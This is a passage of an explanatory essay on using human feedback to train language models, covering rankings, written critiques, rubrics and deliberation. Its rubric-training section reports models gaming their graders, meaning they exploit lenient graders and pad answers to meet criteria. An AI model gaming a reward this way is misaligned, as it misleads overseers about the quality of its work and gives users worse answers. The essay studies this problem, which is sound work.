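The version that worked best for Tang and Feng uses only the order of the answers. The top answer is the likeliest choice, and each step down the order cuts the probability by a constant factor, however close or far apart the answers are. They used this formula to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best two out of five answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a judging model preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 53% of the time, compared with 40% after ordinary DPO. The same formula scored 49% when trained only on pairs, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the formula rather than the richer rankings. Correcting for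 answer length cut the lead over DPO to less than a point (42.0% to 41.2%). A gain on Arena-Hard, from 32.6% to 37.2%, is more convincing. A reward model supplied all the rankings, though, so the study didn't test how well people would rank the answers. Tang and Feng suspect that long rankings would burden annotators and add noise, and in their tests ranking more than two of the five answers brought no consistent benefit.

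Their best method ignores strength of feeling, whereas Whitfill and Slocum found that adding it helped. The two results are compatible because the data and tests were different, but combining the methods may not combine their improvements. Both methods also leave the question that annotators answer unchanged. A person who enjoys being flattered will rank the flattering answer first, and may well offer to pay more for it.

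## Can a model learn more from written criticism than from a label?

A model can learn more from a critique than from a label, but the gain depends heavily on how the developer turns the critique into training data. In the best recent tests, the improvement was modest, and in some setups critiques did worse than plain labels.

In a critique, a reviewer can identify the part of an answer that went wrong, explain why, and suggest something better. Suppose the mother gets a short version of answer A, and a family counsellor reviews it. All the text in this table is invented.

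| Answer A | Label | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask her what convinced her, and tell her honestly where you disagree. Then plan some dinners together." | A is better than B. | "Starting with her reasons is right. But it ignores the name-calling, which is what is wearing the mother down. She can ban insults without winning the argument about meat." | "Ask her what convinced her, and tell her honestly where you disagree. She can think you're wrong about meat, but she can't call the family hypocrites at dinner. Then plan some dinners together." |

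Training on the label pushes the model towards all of answer A, including its failure to mention the insults. If B doesn't mention them either, more labels on the same pair won't reveal the problem.

Written comments add little to the narrower task of working out which answer people prefer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed HelpSteer3, a public dataset that includes annotators' written comments, and found that the labels already held most of the information needed to recover the group's preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed and how large a difference they saw between the answers. This is roughly what one would expect, since a comment such as "it ignores the name-calling" shows how to improve an answer more directly than it shows which answer the annotator prefers.

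### Revising the answer and training on the revision

The oldest of the current methods trains a model on its own answers after it has revised them in response to criticism. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this with summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote a summary of each post, and annotators described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions of each summary, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the revision that best used the comment when given only the post.

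A model can write a better summary with good advice in its prompt than without it. The last step leaves out the critique so that the model learns to write the better summary unaided. Researchers call this kind of transfer distillation.

Human judges preferred the critique-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the human-written summaries themselves. The same annotators had also labeled which summary in a pair was better, and a reward model trained on those labels beat every fine-tuned model by picking the best of 64 candidates for each post. It had an advantage, though, because generating 64 candidates takes far more computation than generating one. When the researchers combined the two methods by picking the best of 64 summaries from the critique-trained model, judges preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of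 the time, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback had taught different things.

As a control, the same study had the model revise summaries without seeing the annotator's comment, with only an instruction to improve them. Judges preferred these revisions to the original summary 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when the model had seen the comment, so most of the improvement came from revising at all. Seeing the comment did make the model more likely to fix the main problem the annotator raised, which it did in 49.6% of revisions, against 30.8% without the comment. Choosing the best of five revisions written with the comment raised the share to 57.4%, which still left many comments unaddressed. Today's models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so they should address more of the comments, but they are also better at improving an answer without human advice.

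### Marking the passage that went wrong

A comment on a long answer may not make clear which sentence it refers to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to give their reasons, and could add a written comment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, then revised the disliked passages one at a time from left to right. An answer with four disliked passages therefore produces five successive versions, and each neighbouring pair serves as a preference label, with the later version preferred.

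This experiment comes closest to comparing critiques and labels for equal annotator time, because the researchers timed the annotators. Choosing between two long answers took 419 seconds on average. Choosing and also marking up both answers took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. Most of the work was reading, so pointing out faults added little time. With short answers, the extra time would probably be a larger share of the total.

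The researchers annotated 277 answers to difficult questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and trained several versions of the model. Human judges then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
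| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 |
| First correction only | 1525 |
| Original answer against the fully corrected one | 1612 |
| Every step in the chain | 1634 |

The gap between 1465 and 1634 means the higher scorer would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The stepwise method still reached 1620 when the researchers cut its training data to the same number of pairs as the others, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap.

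But four judges made only 263 comparisons across seven models, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 4 points to 247. The study also lacks the comparison most needed after the Reddit result, a version in which the model corrected its answers without human highlights. CH-Wang and colleagues note that a language model could supply the highlights, but leave this for later work. They also found that DPO could fail badly on chains of tiny edits, so they used a variant designed for pairs that differ very little.

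### Turning a critique into a reward

Human critiques can also improve the model that scores answers. Some developers now use a generative reward model, which writes a comparison of two answers and then gives a verdict, instead of producing only a number. They usually train it by having it write several comparisons of the same pair and rewarding those whose verdict matches the human label.

A reward model that only has to pick the better of two answers can be right by luck, and training then rewards its bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other one contained historical errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the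 correct verdict on pairs from HelpSteer3, its written comparison failed to match the human's main points 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a smaller specialised model. The test counts any mismatch as a flaw, so it may have penalised some comparisons for good reasons that the annotator hadn't thought of.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, pay the model a bonus for matching the human's reasons:

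> reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong; 1 if it is right; 1 + λ if it is right and the reasons match

A separate language model lists the main arguments in the human critique and in the generated one, and the bonus applies if the two lists overlap enough. The human critique is important because, on 49 test cases, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound only 49% of the time when asked directly, but 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a human one. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for pairs that have only labels.

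They report that a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.8% accuracy across seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores they list for the model with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain looks closer to two points than three. The gain almost disappeared when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried the method on two other models with a smaller dataset. It scored 66.3% against 65.9% for labels alone on one model, and 67.2% against 67.4% on the other.

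Their own method gets more out of the same comments. Li and colleagues used 60,000 labelled pairs, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned those critiques into lists of points that a good comparison should make, and a smaller model learned to write such lists for pairs without critiques. During training, each generated comparison gets a score based on the list:

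> score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points it makes correctly, u the number it leaves out, and e the number it gets wrong. For a list of four points, a comparison that makes two and leaves out two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets one of the missing points wrong instead of leaving it out, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57.

The researchers also use the list when the reward model reaches the wrong verdict in every attempt at a pair. They show the reward model one of its failed comparisons and the points it missed or misstated, but not the right answer, and have it try again. If it now reaches the right verdict, they train it to write that comparison without the hints, which is distillation again, this time applied to the reward model instead of the chatbot.

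On the same 60,000 pairs, this raised average accuracy from 65.9% with labels alone to 69.2% for Qwen3-4B, and from 67.4% to 70.3% for Gemma3-12B. A chatbot trained with the better reward model also did somewhat better on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, scoring 21.4, against 19.2 with the label-trained reward model. But the same comments can help or hurt depending on the method. Simply fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the 12,000 human critiques lowered its accuracy to 61.4%, from 62.9% before any training.

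This is the strongest recent evidence for critiques, but the comparison didn't hold human effort equal. Li and colleagues fixed the number of pairs and didn't count the time people spent writing critiques, which they could have spent labelling more pairs. Only the critique method had help from Qwen3.7-Max. The human comments also weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers stopped improving the list-writing model after its initial training on critiques, Gemma's seven scores averaged 66.7%, slightly below labels alone. But the researchers also report that performance rose steadily as they increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000.

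### Criticism that users offer unasked

Chatbot users often criticise answers without being paid to. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of the messages retried a request with added feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% were praise. After a user's fifth message, the share of retries with feedback was 83%.

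To train on these messages, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answer the user had complained about. They also had a model summarise each user's tastes from past conversations. A reward model given this summary scored both versions, and the researchers threw out any rewrite that scored below the original. They trained on the remaining pairs with DPO, including the summary in the prompt so that the model would learn what each user wanted instead of applying one person's taste to everybody.

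They report that the method beat their baselines at personalisation and at following instructions, and that a human study supported this. It also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users. The researchers generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" from wrong solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had already located the errors. Real users don't always know which step is wrong, and some complain about steps that are right.

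Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are less optimistic in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, where they found feedback hard even to identify. They labelled every user turn in about a hundred conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o mini against those labels. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. A message like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" might be a complaint or just the next request. Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good response, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

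They then had a stronger model answer the original requests twice, once from scratch and once using the old answer and the user's complaint. In one of their two datasets, a reward model given the complaint scored the answer written with it higher 48% of the time, no better than chance. This fell to 19% when the reward model was given only the original request. Fine-tuning on the content of complaints helped with the short, researcher-written questions of MT-Bench but not with the longer and more complex requests in WildBench.

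One likely reason is that people's follow-ups often add new information. Suppose the mother gets a good answer and writes back, "Shorter please, I'm on the bus." If a developer trains the model to give the short version in reply to her first message, the model learns to guess at circumstances that message didn't mention.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Jin and colleagues filtered heavily and found the filtering essential. They also trained on the contrast between the old and new answers, which worked better for them than imitating the new one. But their filter discards a user's correction when a reward model scores the original answer higher. If an ordinary user had made the counsellor's point about insults, and the reward model had scored the gentler original higher, the chatbot would never have been trained on the correction.

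### Whose reasons, and are they the real ones?

People in Wu's experiment confidently explained choices they had never made. This is a problem for methods that reward a model for matching human reasons, because they will teach it invented reasons as readily as real ones. It is less of a problem for methods that use criticism to revise an answer. If the counsellor says that the answer ignores the name-calling, fixing this may improve the answer even if she actually disliked its tone. The developer can also show her the old and new versions without saying which is which, and see whether she prefers the new one.

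Written feedback may also give more influence to people who write well. In their 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues wrote 100 critiques themselves, often spelling out what the new summary should include, and a model trained on them beat an existing instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. A model trained on 100 critiques from crowdworkers did worse than that version. People who mark more faults can also gain influence. In the method of CH-Wang and colleagues, someone who marks nine faults produces nine times as many training pairs as someone who marks one. Developers could fix this by giving each person the same total weight. Highlighting and tick-boxes help people who find writing difficult, but not people who can't say what bothers them, for whom a label may work better.

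All of these methods also put a language model between the critic and the trained chatbot. That model interprets the comment "ignores the name-calling" and generates a fix. One model might add a calm sentence about insults, while another might tell the mother to punish her daughter. The critic usually doesn't see the result.

The hardest objection to answer is that nearly all of this evidence concerns the quality of ordinary work: summaries, questions about documents, code, maths and creative writing. People disagree about these too, but mostly agree that a summary shouldn't get the facts wrong. The reward formulas of Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues depend on that agreement, because they give no credit for the reasons in a comparison that reaches the "wrong" verdict. A critique can therefore add detail to the majority's label but can't challenge it. If most annotators preferred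 answer A, a thoughtful case for household rules and answer B would score zero.

### Letting people correct what a model has inferred

One recent method tests people's reasons on moral questions without asking them to write those reasons down. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start from the fact that a choice alone doesn't show what mattered to the person choosing. They had a language model generate reasons for both sides of many everyday moral dilemmas and condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The model also placed each option on each dimension.

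Participants made 20 choices each. In one version of the experiment, they saw three plain-English statements after every choice about what it seemed to show about their preferences, and could keep or remove each statement. In another, they could change how strongly each statement applied. The researchers then found the set of weights θ, one for each dimension, that minimised

> penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

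where θ̄ is the set of weights implied by the participant's corrections. The middle term keeps the weights from growing too large on the basis of 20 choices. The number μ determines how far to trust what people say about themselves over what they chose.

On the moral dilemmas, people's corrections helped predict choices that the model hadn't seen, which suggests that the corrections weren't mostly invention. Keeping or removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over the same model without corrections, and adjusting the statements' strength raised it by 2.3 points. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. The best results came from values of μ between 0.01 and 1, below the 2 that the researchers used in the live experiment, so people's accounts of themselves deserved some weight, but less than the researchers first gave them.

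A parallel experiment with films shows why the weight should be limited. Adjusting the strength of statements again improved accuracy, by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing them made no reliable difference (−0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included those corrections, so people can recognise themselves in a description that predicts their choices no better.

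Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted individual choices but did not train a chatbot on the results. They also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for the dilemmas, and no participants tested them. The method also limits people to correcting statements that a language model wrote. A father who objects to answer A because he believes children owe their parents obedience may find a statement about tradition and adjust it. If no statement comes close to his reason, he would need a blank box to write it in.

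## Can people's reasons be turned into criteria that score an answer?

Researchers can turn people's reasons into criteria, and scores based on those criteria predict fairly well which answers a group will prefer. Training a model on these scores is riskier, because it can learn to meet more of the criteria while its answers get worse.

### Collecting criteria from a crowd

The largest attempt to do this for contested questions is OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI also used these people's views when revising its Model Spec. Each person saw up to 20 invented prompts on subjects such as universal basic income, or how to talk to a child about being gay. After ranking four answers to a prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should strongly avoid this) to 10 (an answer should strongly do this).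 Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these.

Unlike preference labels, the ratings record strength of feeling, so forty people who strongly object to hearing the daughter out can outweigh sixty who mildly like the idea. But raters face no penalty for giving a −10, so people who exaggerate gain influence.

Language models then removed entries such as "+1", along with criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which OpenAI released in two versions. The full version keeps all the criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even where they conflict. For the core version, a language model with human reviewers rewrote the criteria as things an answer should do, merged duplicates, and kept up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

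The core version is easier to use, but it hides disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user wants it. Both have positive average ratings, but the core version includes neither. It also doesn't show how strongly people felt, since every core criterion counts equally. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

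### From ratings to a score

In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

> score = (sum of mean rating × raters^(1/4), over the criteria met) / (highest achievable sum)

Here is how that works with three invented criteria for the mother's question:

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
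|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking for the daughter's reasons | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Suggests a meal that everyone can eat | +4 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Tells the mother that she is wrong about meat | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The best answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the third, for a total of 16 points. An answer that asks for the daughter's reasons but also tells the mother she is wrong scores (12 − 10)/16, or 2/16. One that only asks for the reasons scores 12/16. In the core version, the score is the share of criteria that an answer meets.

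The fourth root means that sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. This keeps unusual criteria from disappearing, but it gives a lot of weight to people who write their own. If a father writes "backs the parents' authority" and rates it +10, his criterion counts as much as one that sixteen people rated +5 on average. The score can't reflect whether the other fifteen would have agreed with him or strongly objected. Averaging also hides conflict, because a criterion that eight people rate +10 and eight rate −10 contributes nothing, just as if nobody cared about it. OpenAI released the raw data partly so that people could try other ways of combining the ratings.

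### Do the scores match what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants. For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that incorporated up to three of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the full scores agreed with that order on 75% of pairs, and the core scores on 76%.

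The second measure is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose every pair of answers splits people 70–30. A score that always matched the majority would match only 70% of individual choices. A score that matched the majority on three pairs out of four would match 60% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). So accuracy of around 60% may be close to what any single score could achieve on questions like these.

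Four core criteria predicted an average ranking as well as the full list of about fifteen did. The discarded criteria may still matter to a minority of people, because averaging can hide their effect on those people's rankings.

The new answers may also have made the test easier, since the researchers had written one of the three to meet the criteria. On the four original answers, agreement with the crowd's order was only 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core. Hitzig and colleagues say the two tests are hard to compare because they used different answers. I still give the lower figures some weight, because participants wrote their criteria while looking at the four original answers.

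A rubric also lets a reader see where an answer lost points. For a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. GPT-5-Chat's answer didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it lacked the three conversation starters and short script that another criterion required. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell parents how to express love can delete that criterion and score the answers again. GPT-5-Thinking would still score higher, meeting all three remaining criteria while GPT-5-Chat met two.

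### Criteria written by doctors

OpenAI asked experts, rather than a crowd, to help write the criteria for HealthBench, its 2025 test of answers to medical questions. The test has 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped choose and write the criteria and check the model's grading.

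Doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of their judgments and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, although usually only two doctors had judged each case. Differences between doctors, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance, so removing a few harsh doctors or badly worded criteria wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement.

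Clearer questions might help a little. When a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because doctors can agree that an answer should admit it. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring for a developer who would otherwise hire one doctor to grade each answer. It is much less reassuring when an answer is borderline, because a second doctor might well have disagreed with the first.

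Doctors also have an authority over medical questions that nobody has over the mother's question. A family counsellor may know which replies tend to calm a quarrel, but has no special standing to decide whether the daughter is right about meat.

### Values drawn out by interview

Asking people to write criteria assumes that they can say what matters to them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and had GPT-4 interview them instead. Each person chose one of three difficult prompts, one of which came from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework.

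The interviewer first asked what a chatbot should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked about a choice of their own and what they had paid attention to when making it. It then set aside purely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but wanting it to be quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects something they value. GPT-4 put the remaining considerations on a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. One criterion for a question about abortion was whether the chatbot could help the user find people in her life with more experience and wisdom. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

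To work out how the values fit together, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. If people think value B is wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the support for B also counts toward C's ranking.

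About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The graph also seemed to reflect relevant experience. On the abortion prompt, the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion was what the researchers called "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is attractive because nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were, but it concerns only one value on one question.

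The stories are the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how well GPT-4 writes stories. They acknowledge this risk, and could test it by showing other participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change and asking whether they approve of that too.

The study's evidence that the values apply widely is also ambiguous. Participants approved cards from other prompts about as often as cards from the prompt they had chosen (38.3% and 38.2%). The values may carry over well to new situations, or the cards may be so general that they fit a question about homework as well as one about abortion. The researchers didn't train a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

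### Training on a rubric

Researchers have trained models on rubrics, mostly in medicine and science. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. Each criterion had a weight w, which was 1.0 if it was essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. A criterion about avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9. In the simplest version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met:

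> reward = (sum of w over the criteria met) / (sum of all w)

If an answer met one essential criterion and avoided one mistake, but missed an important criterion and an optional one, its reward would be 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o mini graded them. Checking a maths answer with a program is a special case of this formula, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

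A different version worked better overall. The grader read the whole rubric and then gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
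| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics clearly helped on this test, but HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may have favoured models trained with rubrics. In a separate experiment, training on science rubrics improved scores on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% in relative terms. This is better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

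The last two rows of the table are close, so a model with a good reference answer could write a rubric about as useful as a doctor's. This would help developers who want cheap medical rubrics. It would help much less with the mother's question, because whoever wrote the reference answer would already have to decide how she should treat her daughter.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards based on a program's check of the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training on both kinds of reward beat training on either alone. OpenAI sees a trade-off between rubrics and ordinary reward models. People can read and edit a rubric, but developers usually check it against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model learns from far more preferences, but may learn to reward flattery without anyone noticing.

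### When a better score means a worse answer

A model in training will exploit an inaccurate grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with two graders, GPT-4o mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. When GPT-4o mini graded medical answers, the share of these judgments that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often a criterion required two things and the grader had accepted an answer that met only one.

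Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the grader, for both training and testing. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from answers that it wrongly scored highly, although they used the same grader for every method they compared.

Accurate grading didn't stop the model from padding its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the model before and after training with the better grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

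The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A doctor can list the facts that a good answer needs, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user to see a doctor, which a model can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer.

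The rubrics came from *RubricHub*, a collection that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated automatically. They made the rubrics detailed because broad criteria gave different answers similarly high scores. More detail makes it easier to tell answers apart, but it also gives a model more items to include. HealthBench's human-written rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding problems, though they still mostly reward answers for what they include.

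Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved this explanation. They also used language models for all judgments of quality and trained only once in each set-up. But the gap between judging with and without the rubric is large, and it appeared to some degree in every main run.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that an answer could need to be overly long to earn full marks on CoVal's full version, and that training models to maximize the score could encourage padding. Four core criteria leave less room for padding than fifteen. Even so, GPT-5-Thinking's answer to the parent, which met all four, is more than twice as long as GPT-5-Chat's.

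*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria each time a prompt comes up, so that a model can't rely on a fixed list. This makes a rubric harder to game but doesn't add missing penalties. It might also help to write more criteria about errors and length, or to stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood peaked at about the same point as the panel's scores, so developers could use it to tell when further training is no longer helping.

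### Who supplies the criteria and who applies them

CoVal's participants saw six ready-made criteria before they wrote their own. Hitzig and colleagues recognise that these may have anchored people, who could rate the ready-made criteria without mentioning a concern of their own. For example, a father who wants a chatbot to respect parents' authority might write that in an empty box, but settle for a criterion about "family harmony" if he saw one first. The researchers could measure this effect by having half the participants write their own criteria first.

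People's own reasons can still end up in the criteria. In the basic-income example, one informally worded criterion, apparently a participant's own, is that the model should consider a payment that would stop people starving without covering all their bills. The core version kept this idea in tidier language.

The cleaning may also have removed reasonable criteria. A language model classified criteria as unclear, contradictory or redundant, but one it classified as contradictory may make sense to the person who wrote it. For example, "Be kind about her belief but tell her it's wrong" is a reasonable request that could be mistaken for a contradiction. Human reviewers checked some of this work, and outsiders can use the full version to look for mistakes in the core version, but the full version doesn't include the entries removed in the first round of cleaning.

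Applying the criteria also takes judgment. One of the four for the parent's question asks for a neutral tone without personal opinions. Another asks the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The criteria were supposed to be compatible, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably not consider that affirmation neutral. In the published scores, GPT-5-Chat meets both criteria. Yet its answer leaves a blank for the family's belief and recommends treating everyone kindly, which falls well short of affirming moral equality. The parent could read the criterion and the answer and dispute the mark, which she couldn't do with a reward model's score.

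## Does discussion improve the judgments people give?

Discussion can inform people and bring their views closer together, but it doesn't reliably make their judgments more accurate. In one recent experiment, reading good arguments improved people's answers, but discussing those arguments afterwards led to no further improvement.

Annotators judging replies to the mother usually work alone and take a few minutes. They may never have heard a teenager describe being overruled at every meal, or a parent describe cooking two dinners a night. Spending an afternoon with such people might improve their choices, or it might just make them agree with whoever talked the most.

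### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known way to collect judgments after discussion is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a procedure in which organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public on a set of proposals. They then give participants briefing materials that experts have checked for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then take the same survey again.

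The second survey is meant to show what the whole public would think if everyone had the time and information to consider the issue. An ordinary survey can't show this, because many people answer questions they have never thought about. But the public hasn't spent a weekend on the issue and may not accept the conclusions of people who have. The results also reflect the particular briefings participants read, which somebody had to choose.

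A judgment can improve in several ways. It becomes more accurate if it moves towards a correct answer, more stable if the person would give it again next month, and more acceptable if people who would have chosen differently can live with it. One kind of improvement doesn't guarantee another, since a group can agree on a mistake. For the mother's question, accuracy matters for details such as whether a vegetarian teenager needs supplements. There is no agreed answer about what she owes her daughter, so a developer would care more about stability and acceptability there.

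### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the aim was to discuss principles that chatbots could reflect.

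*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video, with each country meeting separately. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions, to show how far opinions would have changed anyway. Software ran the small groups, keeping a queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't volunteered to talk, and intervening when someone was uncivil. A queue stops one person from talking over everybody else, but a confident speaker may still have more influence than a hesitant one.

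This table gives the percentage of participants in favour of four of the proposals, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user isn't informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
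| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

The first two proposals show that participants cared a lot about whether users know what a chatbot is doing. This also mattered for humanlike chatbots. Opinion on them was divided in most countries, but large majorities everywhere opposed making them as humanlike as possible without telling the user. A condition like this would be hard to record in a preference label, because an annotator may see the same two answers whether or not the user has been told.

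Some of the changes came from people forming an opinion for the first time. In the United States, support for the second proposal rose by 10.7 percentage points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 8.1 points and opposition fell by 2.9. Americans seem to have changed their minds more often on the first proposal, where opposition rose from 36% to 52%, too large a rise to have come only from people who had been undecided. The effect of discussion also differed by country, with Spain moving strongly towards humanlike chatbots and Germany slightly away from them.

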